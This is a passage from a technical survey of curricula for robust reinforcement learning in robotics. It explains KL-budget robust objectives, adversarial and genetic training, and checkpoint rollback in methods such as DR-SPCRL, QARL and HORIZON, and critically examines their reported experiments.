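$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi,\varepsilon)=\min_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)}J(\pi,P).$$

Nobody can search through all possible dynamics directly, but duality replaces the search with a problem in one variable. Instead of forbidding the opponent to leave the ball, charge it a price $\beta$ for each nat of divergence from the nominal dynamics. At a given price, the opponent's best choice is to make each next state more or less likely according to its value $V(s')$:

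$$P(s')\propto P_0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}.$$

Bad next states become more likely, and a low price exaggerates them more. Substituting this choice back gives the worst expected value after one step:

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[V(s')\right]=\max_{\beta\ge0}\left\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\right]-\beta\varepsilon\right\}.$$

The expectation on the right uses only the nominal dynamics, so ordinary simulation can supply the samples. In deep reinforcement learning, a second network learns to predict the best $\beta$ for each state and action.

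Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has a 10% chance of falling at each stride, and that staying up is worth 100 and falling is worth 0.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case chance of a fall | Worst expected value | Best $\beta$ | Chance of ten strides without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90 | Infinite | 35% |
| 0.01 | 14.5% | 85.5 | 237 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 74 | 88 | 5% |
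| 1 | 69% | 31 | 33 | Under 0.001% |

Starting with a large budget harms training because the adversary acts at every step and the damage accumulates. At $\varepsilon=1$, hardly any sequence of ten strides ends well, so value estimates are low whatever the policy does, and good actions are hard to tell from bad ones.

Methods of this kind have mostly kept the budget fixed, and until recently they worked mainly on small tabular problems. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended them to continuous actions in *DR-SAC*. A fixed budget can improve robustness to noise but reduce performance without it. In one experiment in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, by Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), training at $\varepsilon=1$ raised the return under the heaviest sensor noise from about 500 to 1,800, but lowered the return without noise from about 3,500 to 3,000.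 Their method, DR-SPCRL, increases the budget during training.

### Letting the price set the pace

In the dual formula, $\varepsilon$ appears only in the term $-\beta\varepsilon$. When $\beta$ is at its best value, a small change in $\beta$ has no first-order effect, so the worst expected value falls with $\varepsilon$ at the rate $\beta$ (the envelope theorem). In the table, raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 would lower the worst expected value by about 0.9 points.

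The policy pays this cost at every later step too. With discount factor $\gamma$, the costs add up to

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{rob}}}{\partial\varepsilon}=-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta,$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average of $\beta$ over the states and actions that the policy meets under the worst-case dynamics. A high $\bar\beta$ means that a little more robustness would cost a lot of return.

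DR-SPCRL adapts the objective of self-paced learning from the previous section. The budget takes the place of the task, and the penalty becomes a squared distance from a target budget $\varepsilon^*$:

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\ J_{\text{rob}}(\pi,\varepsilon)-\eta\,(\varepsilon-\varepsilon^*)^2.$$

Following the slope of this objective with step size $h$ gives

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+h\left[2\eta\,(\varepsilon^*-\varepsilon_t)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta\right].$$

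The first term pulls the budget towards the target, while the second holds it back. The budget therefore rises quickly when robustness is cheap and slowly when it is expensive, and it can fall if the price rises. (Satheesh and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the weight $\eta$.)

### The budget can stop short of its target

The rule comes to rest when the two terms are equal:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rest}}=\varepsilon^*-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\bar\beta}{2\eta}.$$

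If $\gamma=0.99$, the first factor is 99. If $\bar\beta$ stays at 0.01, with $\eta=5$ and a target of 0.5, the budget settles at $0.5-0.099\approx0.40$. If $\bar\beta$ were just above 0.05, the budget would stay at zero.

The published algorithm does nothing to close the gap. It clips the budget to between zero and the target after each update, then returns the final policy whatever the budget has reached. Longer training doesn't help either. Satheesh and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's distance from a stationary point at the target budget, but part of that bound is proportional to $\bar\beta/2\eta$ and doesn't shrink with more updates. Anyone using the method should therefore report the final $\varepsilon$ along with the target.

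A larger $\eta$ narrows the gap but makes the pace less responsive to the policy's difficulties. The right $\eta$ also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies $\bar\beta$ by ten, so the same $\eta$ would leave a gap ten times as wide. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ matters just as much. The update rule in the paper's first version omitted it, and a later convergence analysis included it. Without it, the budget in the example would settle at 0.499.

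### Does the price measure what the rule needs?

The derivation has several weak points. First, $\bar\beta$ should be an average over worst-case dynamics, but the algorithm averages over stored transitions from the nominal simulator. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.002 while a robot is steady and 0.03 while it is about to fall. If the robot is about to fall 10% of the time in the nominal simulator and 30% of the time under the worst-case dynamics, the algorithm uses an average of 0.0048 instead of the correct 0.0104. In the example above, the budget would then settle at about 0.45 instead of 0.40. The error could go in either direction, but a policy probably spends more time close to failure under worst-case dynamics, so the algorithm will tend to underestimate $\bar\beta$ and raise the budget too fast.

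A KL ball also doesn't correspond to a range of physical parameters. Friction usually stays the same for a whole episode, but the opponent can choose different dynamics at every step, which makes it more pessimistic than any fixed friction. It is too weak in another respect. If the next position of a foot is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting its mean by $m$ gives a KL divergence of $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. A change in friction that moves the foot by 1 mm therefore gives 0.5 nats if $\sigma$ is 1 mm, but 50 nats if $\sigma$ is 0.1 mm. A budget of 1 nat covers only the first case, even though the physical change is the same in both.

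In the extreme case, the simulator has no randomness, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state. Every other next state has a nominal probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite if the opponent gives any of them positive probability. The ball therefore contains only the nominal dynamics, however large $\varepsilon$ is, and the correct $\beta$ is zero everywhere.

This matters for the experiments because Satheesh and colleagues describe their nominal dynamics as deterministic. Their algorithm trains the $\beta$ network on stored transitions, each with a single next state, so the expression inside the dual's braces reduces to $V(s')-\beta\varepsilon$, which is largest at $\beta=0$. If the network learned $\beta=0$ exactly, each update would close a fixed fraction of the distance to the target regardless of the policy's progress, and the adaptive curriculum would be a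 preset schedule.

The reported budgets rise smoothly towards the target of 1. Satheesh and colleagues attribute this to the cap on step size and the weight $\eta$, but a $\beta$ near zero would produce the same curves. In one sensitivity test they set $\eta$ between 0.1 and 1, which makes the initial pull $2\eta\varepsilon^*$ at most 2. If the main runs used similar weights, $\beta$ must have been below 2 for the budget to leave zero, even though returns in these tasks run into the thousands. $\beta$ may still have carried some information, since an imperfectly trained network can track something useful, but it wouldn't be the quantity defined in the derivation.

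Random dynamics cause the opposite problem. The first small departure from the nominal dynamics does the most damage per nat, and the table shows that the exact marginal damage per nat is infinite at a budget of zero. A rule that started at zero and used this exact value would stay there.

### Four simulated robots

Satheesh and colleagues tested DR-SPCRL in the MuJoCo physics simulator on the hopper, the walker, the humanoid and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. They combined it with three common algorithms, PPO, SAC and DDPG, and trained each policy for a million steps with five random seeds. In the final tests, they applied three kinds of disturbance at five strengths each. They replaced some actions with random ones, added noise to the observations, or varied body mass, damping and friction by up to 50% in either direction.

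There were six baselines:

- ordinary training, with $\varepsilon=0$;
- a fixed budget of 1;
- a budget that rises linearly from 0 to 1;
- a budget drawn at random between 0 and 1;
- a version of ACCEL that edits values of $\varepsilon$ with a high average $\beta$;
- SPACE, which raises the budget when the robust value stops improving.

The tasks, algorithms and disturbances make 180 combinations, and DR-SPCRL came first or second in 154 of them. Satheesh and colleagues put its average gain over the second-strongest method at 24.1%. The average conceals a wide spread. These are the mean returns, with 95% confidence intervals, at the widest variation in mass, damping and friction:

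| Task and algorithm | Ordinary training | Fixed budget | Best rival | DR-SPCRL | Gain over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, SAC | 2192 ± 380 | 2193 ± 103 | 2474 ± 282 (linear) | **2642 ± 221** | 7% |
| Walker, SAC | 849 ± 414 | 805 ± 235 | 1060 ± 627 (random budget) | **1662 ± 625** | 57% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 130 ± 44 | 124 ± 28 | 130 ± 44 (ordinary) | **240 ± 50** | 85% |
| Hopper, SAC | 502 ± 91 | 459 ± 53 | 514 ± 129 (linear) | **596 ± 139** | 16% |
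| Half-cheetah, DDPG | 2224 ± 169 | 2136 ± 220 | 2224 ± 169 (ordinary) | **2711 ± 172** | 22% |
| Walker, DDPG | 269 ± 111 | 290 ± 83 | 402 ± 71 (random budget) | **469 ± 79** | 17% |
| Humanoid, DDPG | 132 ± 27 | 147 ± 32 | 147 ± 32 (fixed) | **217 ± 45** | 48% |
| Hopper, DDPG | 353 ± 99 | 415 ± 102 | **629 ± 179** (random budget) | 555 ± 305 | −12% |

The largest percentage gain, on the humanoid, is among the least impressive because its return of 240 is close to failure. The same method earned 5078 when the only disturbance was a random action one time in ten. Many of the other intervals overlap. Some returns elsewhere in the results are negative, and a percentage gain has no clear meaning there, so any overall percentage depends heavily on how one combines the tests. Satheesh and colleagues reported a gain of 11.8% in the first version of the paper. In the abstract of the 2026 version,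 they describe the 24.1% as a gain over fixed or heuristic schedules, a slightly different comparison from the one in the text.

A policy can perform better under disturbance without being more robust. On the half-cheetah with DDPG, DR-SPCRL beat ordinary training by 22% at both the mildest physical variation (up to 10%) and the widest. Both policies lost about 70% of their return between the two tests. DR-SPCRL had learned to run faster, and it kept that lead without becoming less sensitive to the physics. On the walker with SAC, by contrast, its lead grew from 26% to 96%, which suggests greater robustness.

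Fixed budgets also had puzzlingly little effect with SAC. At the widest physical variation, the walker scored 849 with no budget, 805 with a budget of 1 and 817 with a linear ramp between them, but 1662 with DR-SPCRL. Since the first three scores are so close, the timing of the increase would have to matter a great deal to explain DR-SPCRL's higher score. Satheesh and colleagues suggest that worst-case training adds variety to the dynamics and so improves exploration, but a fixed budget should do that too. PPO was more sensitive to the budget. A fixed budget often produced flat learning curves on the hopper, and at the widest physical variation the half-cheetah scored 134 with the linear ramp, 386 with ordinary training and 935 with DR-SPCRL.

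None of the baselines varied mass, damping or friction during training. The one labelled "domain randomization" randomized $\varepsilon$. The experiment therefore compares ways of scheduling a budget and provides little evidence about whether a budget works better than widening physical ranges.

The Wasserstein distance would avoid the problem with deterministic simulators. It depends on how far probability has to move, so a small shift in a foot's position is a small distance even without noise. However, when Satheesh and colleagues tested an existing robust method based on this distance, without a curriculum, it earned almost no reward on the half-cheetah and the walker. They attribute this to excessive conservatism. A gradually growing budget might reduce it, but they leave that to future work.

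### Opponents that learn

One can train a second policy to find the worst case instead of calculating it. Pinto and others introduced *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, or RARL, in 2017. A protagonist tries to do the task while an adversary applies disturbing forces to the protagonist's body. Both observe the same state, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Training alternates between them, freezing one policy while the other learns. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can do better by changing alone.

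This setup can be unstable. Suppose a robot can brace left or right, and stays up only if it braces towards the side the push comes from. While the adversary always pushes from the left, the robot learns to brace left. The adversary then learns to push from the right, the robot switches, and so on indefinitely. At the equilibrium both choose their sides at random, but training each in turn against a frozen opponent never reaches that equilibrium. The problem isn't limited to this invented example. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found RARL unstable even on linear quadratic regulation, a basic textbook control problem.

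The adversary may also overpower the protagonist. The main criticism of such adversaries in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum* (Song and Schneider, 2022) is that, unless an expert limits their power, they quickly settle on a worst case too hard for the protagonist to learn from. The minimax adversary in Dennis and colleagues' hopper experiment did this.

### From random pushes to the worst ones

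Reddi and colleagues limit the adversary's skill instead of its force. Their method, Quantal Adversarial RL or QARL, makes the adversary choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\nu(a\mid s)\propto e^{-J(s,a)/\tau},$$

where $J(s,a)$ is the protagonist's expected return if the adversary does $a$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a very high temperature, the adversary acts at random. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it always picks the most harmful action. Game theorists call the intermediate cases *bounded rationality*, and the resulting balance between the two players a *quantal response equilibrium*.

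Suppose one push would leave the protagonist with a return of 10 and another with a return of 4. At a temperature of $\tau=60$, the adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time, at $\tau=6$ 73% of the time, and at $\tau=1$ almost always. At the higher temperatures, a small change in the protagonist's behaviour changes the adversary's choices only slightly, so the two are less likely to keep cycling through responses to each other.

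This is the same exponential weighting as in the dual formula, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. With a KL budget, we limit how far the opponent can depart from the nominal dynamics and then solve for the temperature, whereas QARL sets the temperature directly. In both cases, lowering the temperature moves training from the average objective towards the worst-case one.

QARL starts with a completely random adversary and lowers the temperature until the adversary is fully rational. The temperature is an input to the adversary's network, so a single network can play at every skill level. During training, QARL samples temperatures from a distribution and adjusts that distribution using the protagonist's progress and a lower bound on the protagonist's performance. Reddi and colleagues report that QARL outperformed RARL and related methods in return and robustness on several MuJoCo locomotion and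 navigation tasks.

An irrational adversary pushes at random, but its pushes can still be as strong as the force limit allows. Although random pushes partly cancel out over time and are easier to withstand than a steady push, they may knock over a robot that hasn't yet learned to stand. Such a robot needs a lower force limit at first. A curriculum could raise both the force limit and the adversary's skill, which are separate controls.

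Wu and Vorobeychik's *Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum Learning* (2022) raises an adversary's strength in levels and skips any that the policy can already pass. If a policy trained at level 2 also passes the tests at levels 3 and 4, training continues at level 5. The method also trains several policies at each level and starts the next level from the best one. The adversary perturbs observations, not physics, so the results don't carry over directly to friction or mass. The skipping rule would work with any ordered set of difficulties, including values of $\varepsilon$, but it requires some extra test episodes.

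### Breeding failures

Forces and noise can't represent every kind of trouble. A robot may be able to climb stairs and jump gaps but fall when a gap follows a staircase, or a motor may lose power halfway through an episode. Song and Schneider search for such cases with a genetic algorithm. They write each scenario as a list of the values that the simulator would otherwise draw at random, such as the size of each obstacle or the time and severity of a motor failure. The list can have any length. In each round of training, their method does the following:

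1. Freeze the policy and generate a population of random scenarios.
2. Run the policy in each scenario and add the ones where it fails to the training set.
3. Choose parents from the failures and swap random sections between them to make new scenarios. Now and then, swap in a section from a freshly generated random scenario.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training set is large enough.
5. Train the policy on that set, then start again with a new population.

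The method is supposed to favour short parents, so that scenarios keep the part that causes the failure and lose irrelevant detail. The printed formula instead gives the longest scenarios the most weight, which is presumably a mistake. In the experiments, scenarios were 20 to 300 numbers long.

According to Song and Schneider, this is a curriculum because scenarios bred from the same parents share sections. The policy can carry over what it learns in one scenario to related scenarios, some of which will be easier. As it improves, old failures drop out of the population and the search has to find new ones. The method has no nominal setting to start from and no range to widen.

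The tests included obstacle courses and simulated equipment faults. In one, a spacecraft has to land even though an engine may lose up to 40% of its thrust at a random moment. With healthy engines, falling freely and firing at full power at the last moment uses the least fuel, but the spacecraft crashes if the engine is weak. A robust policy descends more slowly and burns more fuel. The hopper and walker could lose up to a quarter of the torque in one joint. Song and Schneider compared their method with several others, including RARL, two other adversarial approaches, POET, and the original self-paced method. They report that their policies were two to eight times less likely to fail, without losing reward. They used ten random seeds for most tasks but only three for the obstacle courses, where training took one to two weeks.

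Most of these comparisons count training rounds, which include the same number of training steps for every method but leave out the episodes that the genetic search needs to find failures. Song and Schneider argue that these episodes add relatively little overhead because they run in parallel and don't update the network. They also ran a separate comparison on the landing task that counts all simulator steps. On a physical robot or in a slow simulator, the search would add substantial overhead.

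Selecting only failures favours impossible scenarios, just as ranking settings by failure rate does. Here the impossible scenarios also become parents and pass on their sections, so a few impossible gaps could spread through the whole population. This probably did little harm in Song and Schneider's tests, because they limited the faults to partial losses of power and describe the individual obstacles and fault scenarios as easy. With wider limits, the method would need a separate check that a person or another policy can solve a scenario before it becomes a parent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning* (Song, 2024) later extended the use of curricula for robustness to multi-agent tasks and to libraries of different behaviours that are robust in combination.

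## Undoing an expansion that fails

Any adaptive rule will sometimes widen a range too far. ADR can then narrow the range again, and DORAEMON can use its backup step, but neither restores the policy's earlier weights. Training on easier settings may not repair the damage.

*Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) points out that a failing policy collects poor data, which can slow its recovery. A robot that has learned to topple under a heavy load may keep toppling under a light one.

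The network may also have become harder to train. PPO limits how much an update can change an action's probability in the state where the policy took it. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) found that this protection fails when most of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer are dead. The network then barely distinguishes one state from another, so an update meant for one state changes the policy's behaviour in all of them. Performance collapsed in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. The policies didn't recover, because the networks had also lost much of their ability to fit new targets.

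Too little exploration can cause a different kind of collapse. For continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve around the network's output, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that tends to shrink during training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that, under mild assumptions, the gradient grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of the objective at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls to a tenth, the largest safe learning rate falls to about a hundredth. On a simulated four-legged robot whose ground friction changed every two million steps, ordinary PPO collapsed as $\sigma$ shrank. When they made $\sigma$ follow the values it took under a stable method, ordinary PPO did about as well as that method. Lowering the learning rate instead also prevented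 the collapse, but returns levelled off at about half those of the other methods. *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) also links PPO's collapse more to weak local exploration than to a lack of network capacity.

None of these experiments narrowed a training range after a collapse, so they are only indirect evidence. But the damage was in the weights or in $\sigma$, which narrowing the range does not reset.

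A failed expansion can also erase older skills. The widened range still includes the old settings, which gives some protection, but they come up less often. If four independent uniform ranges double in width, only one episode in 16 falls within all four old ranges. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore advises keeping some earlier cases in training as harder ones are added. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) introduces the uncertainties of a car's powertrain one at a time and uses a regularization term to preserve what the policy learned about the earlier ones. *Continual Domain Randomization* (2024) likewise randomizes a few parameters at a time and uses continual learning to retain the effects of earlier rounds. These methods try to prevent forgetting, whereas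 a rollback reverses it by reloading a saved policy, or *checkpoint*.

### Rollback in a fixed simulator

*Ctrl-Z* alternates 30 training episodes with 20 test episodes and compares the test returns with those of every earlier checkpoint. For $M$ test episodes per policy, it computes

$$\rho=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left(R_i^{\text{now}}>R_j^{\text{old}}\right),$$

the fraction of pairs in which the current policy's episode earned more than the old policy's. Equally good policies score about 0.5. If $\rho$ falls below 0.1 against any checkpoint, meaning that the current policy wins fewer than 40 of the 400 pairs, the method reloads the checkpoint that beat it by the widest margin. Dasagi and colleagues report that this improved DDPG, an unstable algorithm, on five of six simulated tasks and did no harm to a more stable one.

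*For SALE* (2023) describes a milder variant that does not change training. It keeps a separate copy of the best policy and replaces it only when the current policy's worst test episode is better than the saved policy's. This protects the final result but does not repair the policy being trained.

In *Ctrl-Z* the physics never changes, so a lower return means a worse policy. In a curriculum, returns also fall because the settings have become harder. Distinguishing these causes requires testing the policy on both the old and new ranges.

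### One phase of HORIZON

Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, do this for four-legged robots that walk at commanded speeds. They sort the physical parameters into seven groups: actuation (motor strength, speed and stiffness), mass, disturbance (pushes and outside forces), ground contact, inertia, centre of mass, and the joints' starting state. Each group has a near-nominal starting range and an outer limit. The mass multiplier, for example, starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and may widen to between 0.4 and 5. A phase goes as follows:

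1. Choose one group, and hold the other six at their last committed ranges, so that a failure can be traced to the group that moved.
2. Propose a wider range for that group.
3. Train the policy with PPO on the proposed range.
4. Test the policy on the new range and on the old one.
5. If it passes both tests, commit the new range and save the policy, the state of the optimizer and the state of the curriculum.
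6. If it fails either test, record the failed range, reload the last checkpoint, and try either another group or a range between the mastered limit and the failed one.

Saving the optimizer's state matters because Adam, the usual optimizer for PPO, keeps running averages of past gradients. If these averages aren't reset, gradients from the failed range will keep influencing updates to the restored weights.

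The first test requires the policy to stay up and obey its commands in the new range. With $\ell$ for the average episode length, $L_{\max}$ for the longest possible episode and $e$ for the error in following the commanded motion, the conditions are

$$\ell\ge0.85\,L_{\max}\quad\text{and}\quad e\le0.5.$$

The second test runs the new policy in the old range and compares its error and return there with the checkpoint's, $e^*$ and $R^*$:

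$$e_{\text{old}}\le1.05\,e^*\quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{old}}\ge R^*-0.05\,|R^*|.$$

The published settings list the error tolerance as 1.05, which is presumably the whole multiplier. A policy that copes with heavier loads therefore still fails the phase if it has become more than 5% worse at its previous work.

The second test limits forgetting in each phase but not over the whole run, because every commit replaces the checkpoint used for comparison. Ten commits that each lost the full 5% would leave about 60% of the original return. Periodic tests against the first checkpoint would reveal this drift.

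### Searching between success and failure

Write $f^*$ for the mastered limit and $f^-$ for the failed one. The retry is at

$$f=f^*+\alpha\,(f^--f^*).$$

Suppose a robot has learned to handle payloads of up to 2 kg and then fails at 6 kg. HORIZON reloads the 2 kg policy and, if $\alpha=0.5$, retries at 4 kg.

If the policy passes at 4 kg, it becomes the new checkpoint, and the search continues between 4 and 6 kg, starting at 5 kg. If the policy fails there, it loses only the training since the 4 kg checkpoint, and the next attempt is at 4.5 kg.

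If the attempt at 4 kg fails, HORIZON reloads the 2 kg policy again and tries 3 kg. If that succeeds, the 3 kg policy becomes the checkpoint. If not, HORIZON tries 2.5 kg. After enough failures, it stops refining the search and marks a temporary boundary.

Failing either test undoes the expansion. If a robot carries 4 kg well but now stumbles without a load, its policy goes back to the network weights from the 2 kg stage, just as it would if the robot had fallen under 4 kg.

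The actual setting is $\alpha=0.4$, so the first retry would be at 3.6 kg. This is more cautious than halving the gap, and if the policy passes, 60% of the gap is left to search.

Bai and colleagues also trained a version without rollback, and its policy couldn't reliably stay upright in the hard range. They don't specify whether that version still retreated to easier settings after a failure, so the result supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show that restoring the weights is better than narrowing the range alone.

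### Making recoverability measurable

The tests are based on *recoverability*. A harder setting is recoverable if it is close enough to what the policy can already do that the policy can learn to correct its mistakes from its own episodes. For example, a robot gets useful practice from a push that makes it stagger and catch itself, but not from one that always knocks it down within a few steps.

One can't directly observe whether an episode is instructive, so HORIZON counts a range as recoverable if the policy passes both tests after a phase of training in that range. To check that this criterion captures more than staying upright, Bai and colleagues analyzed 1,509 phases from 65 training runs and measured how much further the mastered ranges had expanded three decisions after each phase.

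| Result of the phase | Phases | Average episode length (share of maximum) | Return relative to checkpoint | Later expansion | Phases followed by expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 656 | 0.865 | 1.039 | +0.0635 | 85.8% |
| Passed in the new range, failed in the old | 414 | 0.891 | 0.775 | +0.0285 | 55.6% |
| Episodes too short | 433 | 0.682 | 0.387 | +0.0100 | 16.2% |

The policies in the middle row stayed up slightly longer than those that passed both tests, but they had lost over a fifth of their return in the old range, and less than half as much expansion followed. A rule based only on the new range would have committed all 414 of them, and they would have made up nearly two-fifths of its commits. Across all phases, episode length had a rank correlation of 0.35 with later expansion, compared with 0.52 for a combined score that included performance in the old range.

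However, some of this advantage may be built in, because the mastered ranges expand only when a policy passes the same two tests. The analysis therefore partly shows that policies that pass now tend to pass again soon. A failure also triggers a reload and a smaller proposal, which itself slows expansion. The analysis is reasonable evidence that the second test helps steer the curriculum, but it isn't evidence about robustness at the end of training.

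### Widening four groups beat widening seven

Bai and colleagues trained policies on pairs of groups to find out which groups are worth widening. Actuation and centre of mass worked well together, as did centre of mass and disturbance, while some other pairs made the policy worse at coping with both shifts. Based on these results, they chose actuation, mass, disturbance and centre of mass as the four core groups.

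The main test shifted all seven groups at once, deliberately beyond realistic conditions. An episode counted as a success if it lasted at least 95% of the maximum length with a tracking error of at most 0.4. The table gives success rates in percent over five training seeds. The middle columns show results when only one group is shifted at a time.

| Method | Actuation | Disturbance | Centre of mass | Contact | All seven ± standard deviation |
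|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON, four groups | **69.3** | **68.0** | **71.1** | 94.5 | **36.8 ± 2.5** |
| HORIZON, seven groups | 63.4 | 62.9 | 69.0 | **98.5** | 28.1 ± 1.8 |
| GRAM | 60.7 | 37.9 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 22.7 ± 1.1 |
| Distilled specialists | 45.4 | 26.4 | 49.1 | 78.0 | 16.5 ± 1.2 |
| "ADR" | 50.0 | 9.4 | 34.9 | 54.7 | 14.7 ± 0.7 |

GRAM is a method whose policy has a module for adapting to unfamiliar physics. The distilled policy learned by imitating specialists, each trained with HORIZON on a single group. The specialists mastered wider ranges in their own groups than the seven-group policy did, but the distilled policy was never trained on several shifts at once, and it did badly on the combined test.

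The seven-group policy did better than the four-group policy on contact, inertia and starting state, the three groups that only it had widened. It did worse on the other four groups and on the combination. Bai and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the seven-group run wasted practice on the three extra groups. The four-group policy already succeeded in 91% to 95% of episodes when the test shifted one of them, so there was little left to gain. Only one group moves per phase, so if the groups take equal turns, actuation gets a quarter of the phases in the four-group run but a seventh in the seven-group run.

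The second is that the extra shifts spoil otherwise useful episodes. For example, a robot that slips on near-frictionless ground in its first second learns little about carrying a lopsided load. If each widened group independently left the robot able to recover in 85% of episodes (an invented figure), 52% of episodes would remain recoverable with four groups, but only 32% with seven.

The results fit either explanation. Training the seven-group policy for longer should close much of the gap if wasted practice is the main cause, but would help less if spoiled episodes are.

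Choosing and testing the core with the same kind of shifts could also have inflated its results. Bai and colleagues therefore compared the two HORIZON versions on ten further combinations. The four-group version won seven, but four of those wins were on the core alone or the core plus one other group, where it led by about 10 points. On the six combinations that had played no part in the choice, each version won three, and the average difference was 0.2 points in favour of widening all seven groups. Leaving groups out therefore helped when all the hard groups shifted together, but it wasn't better in general.

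The baseline results call for more caution than the comparison between the two HORIZON versions. Bai and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, and they didn't search GRAM's settings exhaustively or strictly equalize training time. The "ADR" row is also ambiguous. They describe it as adaptive widening, which fits OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, but they cite the paper on *active* domain randomization. *Continual Domain Randomization* explains that the active method starts with wide ranges and looks for the most informative parts. The 14.7% is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI's method performs.

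### Locked knees and stilts

Bai and colleagues tested the policy on a real Unitree Go2 robot without training it further on the hardware. They locked the front or hind knees, lengthened the calves by 15 cm on all four legs or only the hind legs, and attached iron balls of 3 or 5 kg, singly or together. They also combined the longer calves with the iron balls. A run counted as successful if the robot kept its balance and continued walking as commanded without support.

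The HORIZON policy reportedly transferred to these conditions. A policy trained on near-nominal ranges couldn't walk forwards on stilts and fell when its front knees were locked. It could barely stand with its hind knees locked or balance with the 3 kg ball. The paper gives no trial counts or success rates for either policy, so this is only a demonstration. The comparison was also with narrow randomization, so it doesn't show what rollback or the choice of groups contributed on the real robot.

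All the training and testing was on four-legged walking. When a walking robot gets into trouble, the effect soon appears in its reward and episode length, which suits HORIZON's tests. In manipulation, a poor grip may not matter until much later, and Bai and colleagues expect that recoverability there would have to include keeping hold of the object. They also defined the seven groups by hand, and a different grouping might have led to a different core.

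### The price of going back

Checkpoints take up little storage, since most policy networks of this kind are only a few megabytes. The main drawback of reloading one is the lost training. Of the 1,509 phases in the analysis, 853 failed at least one test. If all 853 led to a reload, HORIZON discarded the weight updates from 57% of its phases. It kept only the location of the failure from each, because PPO trains on episodes from the current policy and can't simply reuse those from a discarded one.

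Algorithms that learn from a store of past episodes can keep that data after a rollback. *Ctrl-Z* works with such algorithms, and nothing in its procedure empties the store. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding competition, the author reloaded policies several days old and trained them on everything collected since, including data from the newer policies. The aim was to escape a habit the policies had settled into during continued training, rather than to undo a collapse.

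If the only damage is a shrunken $\sigma$, resetting $\sigma$ takes even less work. Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach targets, then locked its base joint and continued training. When they reset $\sigma$ to its initial value, the arm relearned the task within 100 iterations, much sooner than in runs without the reset. On the real arm, the reset policy averaged a score of 0.045 over 50 targets, while the others averaged about −0.01 (higher is better). That test used one policy per method, so it gives little information about variation between training runs.

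A rollback can also restore a checkpoint that is already damaged. Moalla and colleagues found that the network's internal representation deteriorates long before performance does, so a policy that passes both tests may already be losing its ability to learn. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) compared networks that kept their weights as the set of training environments expanded with networks that restarted from scratch each time. The networks that kept their weights benefited somewhat from earlier training but generalized less well to new environments. HORIZON always builds on old weights, and its tests could miss this problem because they measure current performance.

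### A failed range may still be possible

A failed phase shows that the policy didn't learn a range from a particular checkpoint with the training it had. This is only weak evidence that the range is physically impossible. In HORIZON's seven-group run, an attempt to widen the actuation range failed after about 4,500 iterations, but after some intermediate steps the policy mastered a substantially wider range. The same happened with disturbance and centre of mass.

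The boundary also depends on the network. With a transformer, which keeps a record of recent observations and actions, the seven-group curriculum mastered 46% of the full search range for actuation, 55% for disturbance and 43% for centre of mass. With a plain feedforward network, those figures were 16, 41 and 28 percentage points lower. The transformer could therefore handle much of the range that the feedforward network could not.

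Repeated failures after small steps from a good checkpoint make it more likely that the harder setting is impossible, but they could equally mean that the policy lacks memory, explores too little or needs practice with another parameter first. A physical calculation, like the one for the cart on the slope, would be stronger evidence of impossibility. Success by any other controller at the same setting would prove that the setting is possible. Without either, it is best to treat the boundary as provisional and test it again after the policy has improved elsewhere.

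## Reward thresholds, stopping rules and tests of final robustness

An adaptive curriculum needs a rule for whether to widen the training range after each batch of test episodes. Someone also has to decide when to stop training and whether the finished policy is good enough to use. These decisions need different evidence because mistakes in them have different consequences. Widening too early usually wastes some training time, and the method may be able to narrow the range again. Stopping at the wrong moment wastes computing or leaves a weaker policy, while accepting a bad policy lets it control a robot.

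In HORIZON, the curriculum for four-legged robots, the final test requires longer episodes and smaller tracking errors than the test for widening a range. The policy could therefore practise usefully in a range that HORIZON lists as mastered, but may still fail the final test in much of it.

### What kind of bar to set

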